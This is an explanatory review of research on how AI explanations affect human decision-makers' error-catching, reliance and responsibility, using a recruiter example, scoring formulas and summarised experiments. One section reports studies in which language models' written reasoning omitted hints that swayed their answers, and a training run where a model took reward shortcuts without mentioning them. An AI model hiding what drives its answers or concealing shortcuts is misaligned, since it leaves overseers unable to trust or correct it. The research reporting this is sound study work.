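# Explaining AI advice to human decision-makers: effects on errors and on responsibility

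## AI advice, explanations and how joint decisions are scored

In hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, people now make many decisions after an AI system has recommended an answer. The system often also gives an explanation, meaning some information about why it recommended that answer rather than another. Computer scientists and psychologists have run experiments on how explanations affect the quality of the final decision. Philosophers and lawyers have asked who is responsible if the decision turns out badly, and whether an explanation changes that.

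A recruiter, for example, may have a hundred applications to review. An AI system has ranked the applicants and marked each one "interview" or "reject". She opens the file of the applicant ranked 71st, who is marked "reject". The explanation given is that a two-year gap in employment lowered this applicant's score more than anything else did. She can follow the recommendation or invite the applicant anyway.

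One of that line's two purposes is to expose errors. If the recruiter can see from the file that the gap was parental leave, she has a reason to doubt the low rank, and the mark alone would not have given her one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, describe the hope behind such designs, which is that the explanation should help the person with the final say catch the AI's mistakes and biased suggestions.

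The other purpose of an explanation is to support responsibility. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, writes that people are ultimately responsible for the outcome even where AI takes over much of a task. But it seems unfair to blame a recruiter for a decision if she had no way of seeing the basis for it. If it isn't fitting to blame anyone else either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. An explanation should give the recruiter enough knowledge to make it fair to hold her responsible. It could do this without exposing any errors, or the reverse. For example, she may understand why the system ranked someone 71st without knowing whether that ranking is right.

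The recruiter is the *operator*, the person who receives AI advice and makes the final decision. Her workplace keeps a *human in the loop*, which means that the system only recommends and a person must decide each case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the central promise of this arrangement is that the person will override the system's wrong recommendations. They give hiring as one example, citing a 2021 figure that over 55% of American heads of human resources were already using predictive algorithms for it.

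### Kinds of explanation

Haag distinguishes three types of explanation common in decision support. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. For the applicant in 71st place, it might list the employment gap at minus twelve points and seven years of experience at plus six. When the input is a text or an image, the display usually colours the words or regions that mattered most. How much these scores can reveal depends on how the software computes them. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the input would have changed the output. For example, it might state that the applicant would have been marked "interview" without the gap. An *example-based explanation* shows comparable cases next to the present one, such as three earlier applicants with similar files and the marks they got.

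A *natural-language explanation* is a few sentences in favour of the recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.1 judged the asking prices of used cars and wrote a short explanation for each verdict. If the sentences state the considerations the system relied on, as a human adviser would, they form a *reason explanation*. But they might only make a plausible case for an answer the system reached in some other way, and the two can look exactly alike on the screen.

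Explanations also differ in scope and origin. A *local* explanation covers a single recommendation, while a *global* one describes how the model behaves in general. An operator reviewing one file usually gets a local explanation, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that research on decision-making has largely studied this kind. A *post hoc* explanation comes from an extra procedure run on a finished model. A *built-in* (or intrinsic) explanation needs no such procedure because the model is simple enough to read directly, like a short weighted sum.

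### Four outcomes of advice

With two options, the advice is either right or wrong and the operator either follows it or rejects it. That makes four outcomes:

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence: right decision | Wrong override (under-reliance): wrong decision |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: wrong decision | Corrective override: right decision |

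*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right (correct adherence) and rejecting it when it is wrong (corrective override).

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Schoeffer and colleagues, for instance, apply "over-reliance" to the overall level of following, so that an operator over-relies if she follows the system more often than it is right. They also show why an overall level can mislead. Suppose a system is right in seven cases out of ten and the operator follows it in seven. She gets all ten cases right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four if she rejects three right ones, even though she follows the system equally often. It is therefore better to reserve "overreliance" for individual cases of following wrong advice.

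To place a decision in the table, somebody has to know the right answer, so experimenters choose cases where they do. Mishra and colleagues, for example, had three automotive experts settle which asking prices were reasonable before anyone took part. The recruiter, however, will never find out how the people she rejected would have done in the job. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) raise this as a general difficulty in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, because people outside the laboratory observe the true outcome only for the option they chose. Nearly everything known about the four outcomes therefore comes from experiments rather than workplaces.

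### Why a trust rating measures none of them

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust a system, typically on a seven-point scale. This rating describes the system as a whole, whereas the four outcomes depend on whether the advice was right in each case and what the operator did, so a higher rating does not by itself show success. A recruiter who answers "six" may have accepted all the advice, or she may have caught every error and come to respect the rest.

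Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Each can occur without the other. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best choice available. In their experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice. One group also saw coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust was nearly the same without the highlights (4.45 out of 7) as with them (4.40). But when participants had first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, they switched to the right answer in 38.9% of cases with the highlights, compared with 29.6% without.

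People's ratings of their own reliance on AI are some guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they took its recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. However, the ratings do not show whether people followed the right advice. The share of cases in which people agree with the AI and the share in which they switch to its answer look like more objective measures, but they do not capture appropriate reliance either, because they ignore whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found each of these two measures in eight of them.

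### The scoring formula

Three numbers are enough to score an operator and a system on two-option questions. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *a* be the rate of correct adherence, that is, how often the operator follows the advice when it is right. Let *o* be the rate of corrective override, how often she rejects the advice when it is wrong. Then

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·o

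The first term covers correct advice that she accepts, and the second covers wrong advice that she rejects. Because there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves her with the right answer.

When does the pair beat the AI alone? Schoeffer and colleagues supply the pieces. The AI's own accuracy consists of the right advice the operator follows plus the right advice she rejects. Joint accuracy consists of the right advice she follows plus the wrong advice she rejects. Subtract one from the other and the right advice she follows drops out. What remains is the number of errors she repairs minus the number she introduces, so the pair does better than the AI alone only if

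(1 − p)·o > p·(1 − a)

An operator improves on an AI system's accuracy only if she corrects more wrong recommendations than she rejects right ones, and this gets harder as systems improve. If a system is right 90% of the time, an operator who corrects half of its errors adds five percentage points, but she loses that gain if she also rejects one in eighteen of the right recommendations. An operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong never beats the system. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if she follows a random 70% of the recommendations from a system that is right 70% of the time, joint accuracy is 58%.

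Suppose the system is right about 80 of the recruiter's 100 applicants. Without explanations, she follows 90% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice. She corrects 8 of the system's 20 errors but rejects 8 of its 80 right recommendations, so 80% of her decisions are right, the same as the system would have scored alone. The company then adds explanations, which make both right and wrong advice more convincing. She now follows 95% of the right advice and rejects only 35% of the wrong advice.

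| AI accuracy (p) | Explanation | Correct adherence (a) | Corrective override (o) | Errors caught per 100 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | No | 0.90 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.90 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.35 | 17.5 | 0.65 |

Accuracy has gone up by three points, and the pair now beats the AI alone. But the recruiter catches fewer errors than before, although she was there to catch them. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss this and call the explanations a success. If the system were right only half the time, the same change in her behaviour would not raise accuracy.

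If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often by some amount *d*, whether the advice is right or wrong, joint accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, where p is the share of advice that is right. Accuracy can therefore improve without the operator becoming any better at judging the advice, and the size of the gain depends on how good the system is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance in a way that similarly separates the probability of following advice from the ability to tell cases apart.

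The used-car experiment produced something close to the recruiter's situation. Mishra and colleagues gave 240 people AI advice that was right in 75% of cases by design. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others saw the richest display, which gave separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. Correct adherence rose from 67.8% with the plain display to 77.4% with the rich one, corrective override fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and joint accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. For every extra point of correct adherence, people lost 0.88 points of corrective override; they would have lost one point if the extra following had been completely indiscriminate. The evidence on override is weaker because it rests on the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong, and the differences across the experiment's four displays were not statistically significant.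 The experiment therefore does not firmly establish that the richest display made people worse at catching errors, but it gives no sign that they got better. With all four displays, joint accuracy was below the 75% that the AI would have reached alone.

### Complementarity, and where the formula needs help

Outperforming a poor AI means little, because the operator might have done so by ignoring its advice. The stricter standard is *complementarity*, which means that the human and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Some papers call this positive synergy, and Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" for the weaker standard of outperforming the AI. The recruiter's 83% meets the stricter standard only if she would have scored below 83% unaided.

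The hotel-review experiment illustrates the difference. Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants who were shown highlighted words were right 56.3% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with the AI's 50%. But their own first answers had been right 53.9% of the time, and the improvement was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the pairs had not achieved complementarity.

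They could make this comparison because they had asked for an answer before showing the advice, which Spillner and colleagues call a two-step workflow. In a one-step workflow, the advice appears together with the case, so a recruiter who would have invited the applicant anyway is counted as a case of correct adherence even though the advice had no effect. Schemmer and colleagues also see a moral difference between a person whom the AI's advice led into an error and one who would have made the error unaided. Most researchers seem to agree that a first answer is valuable, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a design with more than one step. Schoeffer and colleagues are less keen because real workplaces often have no independent first judgement, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may stick to it.

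The formula also holds only when there are two options. With more than two, an operator who rejects wrong advice can still choose a wrong answer, so the second term must be multiplied by how often she finds the right answer herself after rejecting the wrong one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into a thousand classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI Avery is 82% accurate and Blake 55%, although they relied on it equally well.

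More fundamentally, Fok and Weld object that appropriate reliance, as defined above, judges people by outcomes. Two loan applications might have identical details and identical advice to lend, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under that definition, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, though no operator could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the operator follows the AI in cases where she should expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

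Following wrong advice can be reasonable in a single case, and this matters a good deal for blame. A recruiter who had every reason to expect the system to be right about an applicant has not obviously done anything wrong by following it. But to find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers still have to count how often people reject wrong advice over many cases.

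## What an explanation reports and how it could expose an error

An explanation can expose a wrong recommendation only if it contains something the operator can recognise as a sign of error. Its contents depend on how the software produced it.

### How software computes an attribution

One common way to compute a feature attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Software can apply the rule to a model by treating its inputs as the members and its score as the winnings.

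Suppose the recruiter's system used only two inputs, years of experience and postcode. For one applicant, the software runs the model on every combination of the two:

| Inputs supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Experience only | 60 |
| Postcode only | 45 |
| Both | 70 |

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software replaces the missing input with typical values from other applicants. The baseline of 50 is therefore roughly the score of an average applicant.

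This applicant scored 70, and the attribution has to divide the extra 20 points between the two inputs. The trouble is that the contribution of one input depends on whether the other is already there. Experience adds 10 points if it comes first (from 50 to 60) but 25 points if it comes after the postcode (from 45 to 70). Shapley's rule takes the average over the possible orders:

- experience: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5
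- postcode: (−5 + 10) / 2 = 2.5

The two values add up to 20, as they should. The same principle applies with more inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

A recruiter who sees "experience +17.5, postcode +2.5" could easily miss how much the postcode affects the score. On its own, the postcode lowers the score by 5 points, from 50 to 45, but it raises the score by 10 once the model also has the applicant's experience. Experience alone adds 10 points, and the two inputs together add 20, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley's rule splits those 15 points equally, so the postcode's value is −5 + 7.5 = 2.5. If the score with the postcode alone had been 40, the postcode's value would have been zero, although the model would still have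 been using it. Such an oversight matters if the company doesn't want applicants' addresses to affect their chances.

Some explanations score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* illustrates the need for pair scores with a fact-checking system that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" appears in both, and the match supports the verdict, but separate scores for each word cannot show this. In the recruiter's case, a pair score would reveal the 15 points. But a system with twenty inputs has 190 pairs, so she could have up to 190 more scores to read for each of her hundred applicants.

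### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produced the model's output. The same thesis distinguishes it from plausibility, how coherent and understandable the explanation seems to people, and from utility, how much it helps them achieve their goal. An operator can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

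The usual experiment is to change an input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the display lists an employment gap as lowering the score by twelve points, a researcher can remove the gap from the file and run the model again. The score should rise, and it should change more than it does when the researcher alters an input the display rates as unimportant.

This sounds decisive, but it depends on what counts as a contribution. The four scores above are enough to produce three different attributions:

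| Method | Experience | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Add the input to an empty file | +10 | −5 |
| Remove the input from the complete file | +25 | +10 |
| Shapley values | +17.5 | +2.5 |

None of these explanations contains a mistake. The methods measure slightly different things about the same model, so the postcode appears to have harmed the applicant, helped a lot or helped a little, depending on the method. A test that removes inputs from the complete file will favour the second method, because both measure the same thing.

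The thesis lists several other families of methods, including gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Mishra and colleagues note that post hoc methods often give conflicting signals about the same model and the same case. The operator normally sees the result of only one method, which she didn't choose.

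Built-in explanations could avoid some of these problems, but they don't seem to help people decide better than post hoc explanations do. Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference in decision performance between the two.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought looks like a reason explanation, but it may not include what caused the answer.

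To test whether a model explains its reasoning faithfully, researchers give it a multiple-choice question and add a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used this method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator can't take length or detail as a sign of honesty.

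Those two models date from early 2025, and the percentages shouldn't be read as fixed properties of a model. A paper from August 2026 found that the faithfulness of a reasoning model's chain of thought varies with where and how preference cues are delivered (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026). Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me*, which extended the test to a range of models that anyone can download, used automatic pattern matching followed by a panel of three language models as judges. A fourth model then checked all 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced.

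A different test removes one step of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the step was necessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had been trained specifically to reason, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions.

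This test is probably too harsh on its own. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for two reasons, either of which would have been enough, she will still reject him when one turns out to be false, even though both were real reasons. Similarly, an unnecessary step may misreport what the model did, or it may accurately report something the model didn't need. The hint test is better evidence of unfaithfulness because the researchers know that the omitted hint changed the answer.

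A product may show the operator only the final answer with a short justification and hide the longer reasoning that came before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases in which one of these texts is more faithful than the other. An operator who reads only the justification may therefore miss an influence that the model wrote down in the hidden reasoning.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally did this in one training run. The developers wanted to penalise shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

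Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such discussion. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model. At the end of it, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would have been useful. But anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. A company that trained its hiring system to write explanations recruiters approve of might get a similar result, since approval depends on how the text reads.

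### Five ways to notice an error

Suppose the explanation is faithful enough to be worth reading. How could it lead an operator to a mistake?

An explanation can show that a system relied on a forbidden or irrelevant input. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A radiologist can see that this is a bad reason without working out the diagnosis herself. The recruiter could object to the postcode in the same way, if the attribution makes it look important enough to notice.

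An explanation may expose an error by stating a false premise about the case that the operator can check. If the system's summary says that an applicant has never managed anyone, but his CV lists three years as a team leader, the recommendation rests partly on a mistake. Sentences are better than bare scores for exposing such mistakes because they contain more claims about the case. But if the sentences are unfaithful, the false claim may not have influenced the recommendation.

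**A missing fact.** A recommendation can be wrong even when everything in the explanation is true, because the system lacked relevant information, as with the applicant's parental leave. No explanation of the model can contain a fact that the model never received, but it can show the operator what the system took into account. She may then notice what is missing, if she has the relevant knowledge herself.

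When the operator has already reached a different conclusion, the explanation lets her compare the system's reasons with her own. The system may have given great weight to the employment gap, which she thinks is unimportant for this job, or it may have relied on a professional certificate that she overlooked, in which case the mistake is probably hers. The comparison only works if she considers the reasons on their merits. Fok and Weld warn that people tend to treat an explanation that matches their intuitions as confirmation, and often find it easier to explain away one that doesn't.

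An explanation can also make the answer itself easier for the operator to check. If she asks a system where Albert Einstein was born and it shows her a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia, she can confirm the answer in seconds without knowing how the system found the sentence.

Most of these routes give her evidence about the system's reasoning, which can be good or bad whether or not the answer is right. Fok and Weld describe two problems this causes. First, a system may be wrong for a believable reason. In their example, it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks sound. Second, a system may be right for a bad reason, and an operator who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work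 out the answer from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

### What an explanation adds to the information in the file

There is a formal argument that explanations cannot contain anything new. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal decision-maker. She knows how likely each outcome is given any information she might receive, she updates her beliefs correctly, and she always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Write R(V) for the payoff she can expect when she has information V. Let X be the case file, Y the AI's recommendation and Z the explanation. The software computes the explanation from the file and the recommendation, and so

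R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

An ideal decision-maker who has the file and the recommendation does no better when she also gets the explanation, because she could have worked it out herself. If the file contains every input that the model uses, even the recommendation adds nothing, because she could have worked that out too.

Real people can't do this. The recruiter may have every fact about the applicant in front of her without knowing what the facts imply about his future performance, and she can't run the model in her head. Guo and colleagues argue that anyone who offers an explanation is relying on this gap between real and ideal decision-makers. The explanation can help people extract information that was already in the file. It can also prompt them to use knowledge the system lacks. The researchers add that information that reveals little about the individual case, such as a general notice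 that the model is often inaccurate, might help more than a detailed explanation if it gets people to use their own knowledge.

The argument lets researchers calculate how much an explanation could help before they test it on anyone. The most that anyone can gain from the file is R(X) minus the payoff from always taking the single action that is best overall. Guo and colleagues calculated this gain for biopsy decisions, using a large set of chest X-rays and patient records. The file could raise the payoff by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a 25% improvement over deciding without looking at the individual patient. They then calculated what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation alone. This gain was much smaller for all four types of explanation they tried, though examples of similar patients did better than feature attributions.

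Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments to find out how much of this information people already use. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were poor at this on their own, so they were leaving a lot of the information in the text unused, and highlighting words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and none of them changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. Guo and colleagues think researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations.

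In the hotel-review study, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for real highlights. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is genuine, but they may have made people read more carefully or made them more willing to follow the AI. Much of the 10-point gain from real highlights might therefore have had little to do with what those highlights showed.

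The same kind of calculation works in the other direction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much information one party's decisions add to the other's. If the recruiter's judgements add a lot to the system's predictions, she knows something useful that the system lacks, and an explanation that prompts her to look for missing facts could lead her to contribute it. If her judgements add nothing, no explanation can make her contribute a missing fact, although it could still help her use the file better.

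### How much an odd explanation should worry the operator

Since the recruiter isn't an ideal decision-maker, a strange-looking explanation can be news to her. How much should it change her mind? Suppose that the system is wrong in 10% of cases. Its explanations look odd to her in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 20% of the cases where it is right. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is wrong when the explanation looks odd:

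P(wrong | odd) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

It is easier to see why with a thousand applicants:

| | Explanation looks odd | Explanation looks normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Advice is right** | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Odd explanations are three times as common among errors as among correct recommendations. But there are nine times as many correct recommendations, so three quarters of the odd explanations accompany correct ones. In these 180 cases, the system bases a correct recommendation on a bad reason, or on one that only seems bad to the recruiter. In the 40 errors with normal explanations, the recruiter sees a believable reason for a wrong recommendation.

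If the recruiter rejected every recommendation with an odd explanation, she would correct 60 errors and introduce 180 new ones. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 78%, even though the explanations are informative. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, rejecting all these recommendations would improve accuracy only if odd explanations were more than nine times as common among errors as among correct recommendations. At a 25% chance of error, rejecting the advice makes sense only if following wrong advice is more than three times as bad as rejecting right advice.

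She does better to treat an odd explanation as a reason to look more closely. If she checks only the cases with odd explanations, she finds an error in one of every four, compared with one in ten if she picked cases at random. If her checks always reveal the right answer, accuracy rises to 96%.

As the system improves, an odd explanation becomes less likely to indicate an error. If the error rate were 2% and everything else stayed the same, a case with an odd explanation would have only about a 6% chance of being an error. The recruiter would then have to check about seventeen such cases for each error she found, and might understandably stop checking.

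### Explanations that let people verify the answer

All of this assumes that the operator can find the right answer once she decides to look. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system states that there is a way through, and the operator has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she can trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow and checking one is fast. It may take a very long time to find out whether a map-like network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each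 connection once.

Fok and Weld suggest that even partial verification can be useful, since a line covering 90% of the path would still save the operator effort. Verification can also be one-sided. A valid path proves that a way out exists, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A small change in the question can make the same explanation useless. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, the operator can't verify the answer from a path to one of them, because she would need to see the shortest paths to all three.

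On this view, faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be useful, at least for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards. If a listener can check the argument, it is useful to her even though it isn't how the speaker reached the answer. The complete set of numerical weights in a large model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it wouldn't help the recruiter. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

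They support their account with a table of earlier studies, which covers 29 combinations of study and task:

| | Complementarity | Unclear | No complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allows verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Explanation does not allow verification** | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. The five successes also come from mazes and questions with definite answers, while most of the other studies used tasks such as predicting reoffending, income or share prices, where no explanation could have let people verify the answer. So the table can't fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of the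 tasks.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. An explanation that is correlated with errors can be useful without revealing the right answer, provided the person isn't already using the information it carries. The odd explanations in the example above verify nothing, but the probability of error rises from 10% to 25% when one appears. This argument seems logically correct, but Fok and Weld's account better describes the experimental results, in which these weaker explanations have rarely been enough to achieve complementarity. The two views are closer if the weaker explanation shows the operator where to look and she then has some way of checking.

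The recruiter often has no way to check the AI's prediction. She can verify that the applicant has a two-year gap in employment, but not that he would have been bad at the job. Chance also limits how much any explanation can help, as in Fok and Weld's example of two identical loan applications with different outcomes.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check AI advice even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. An operator can accept the advice, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check the advice. She weighs the effort of each option against the benefit of a right answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

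In a simplified version of this account, checking is worthwhile if the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the effort of the check. Suppose that an undetected error is as bad for the recruiter as losing an hour of work, and that a check takes ten minutes and always reveals the right answer. With no explanation, each recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a check is worth six minutes of her time and she should skip it. With the explanations from the example above, a check is worth fifteen minutes when the explanation looks odd and about three minutes when it looks normal, so she should check only the odd ones. An explanation can therefore lead to more checking by showing more clearly which cases need it, as well as by making each check quicker.

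Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze.

The effect of highlighting the path depended on the difficulty of the maze. In small mazes, it did not reduce overreliance, presumably because people could easily solve them anyway. In medium-sized mazes, it made no clear difference, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path followed wrong advice less often. In an exploratory analysis, their overall accuracy was also higher.

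The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right, up" and so on), which contains the same information but is tedious to follow. They relied on wrong advice more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who had no explanation. For another group, the researchers made errors easy to spot by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group followed wrong advice, but it had only 15 people.

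Overreliance also fell, as expected, when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to fifty cents. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. They may also explain why many other experiments found no benefit, since checking the explanation often took as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation gave estimates for each ingredient. Judging those estimates was about as hard as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

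But checking was unusually reliable in the maze studies. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path to the end was certain to find the error. Checking a hiring system's explanation may not reveal whether its advice is wrong. The recruiter could confirm that the employment gap is real and the years of experience are correct, and still not know whether to interview the applicant.

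## How people respond to explained advice that is right or wrong

In the maze experiments, every explanation of wrong advice contained a visible mistake. Most explanations don't contain one, so people who see them may reject more wrong advice or may follow more advice, whether right or wrong. To find out which, researchers randomly vary whether people see an explanation and score their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

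### Right and wrong advice both become more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first large experiments of this kind. In earlier studies, explanations often made people more accurate, but the AI would have done better alone. The AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised, so they had few chances to correct it. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

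Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people.

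The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the answer and confidence alone, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. But this overall result hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (Book reviews were different, for reasons discussed below.)

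Bansal and colleagues tested whether better explanations would help by replacing the software's highlights with passages that a researcher had picked by hand. More people found these explanations useful (53% compared with 38% for beer reviews), but people did not make significantly better decisions with them.

Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 240 participants in their used-car experiment to see explanations. The explanations raised joint accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, and by 3.8 points for people who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data. The combined effect was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025).

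The whole gain came from cases in which the advice was right. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but there were so few wrong recommendations that this change could easily be due to chance. People were generally poor at choosing when to reject advice. Across all the displays, they rejected right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced more than two errors for every one they corrected.

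Explanations written by language models seem to have much the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance with ChatGPT. Some were one sentence long, and others added a paragraph of explanation.

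In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4's verdicts were right in 80% of the cases. Each participant judged 20 cases with the verdict alone and 20 with GPT-4's written reasons as well, along with other displays.

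| People and task | AI accuracy | Correct adherence, without → with explanation | Corrective override, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Public, factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Public, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | 86.6% → 88.5% | 24.5% → 20.3% |
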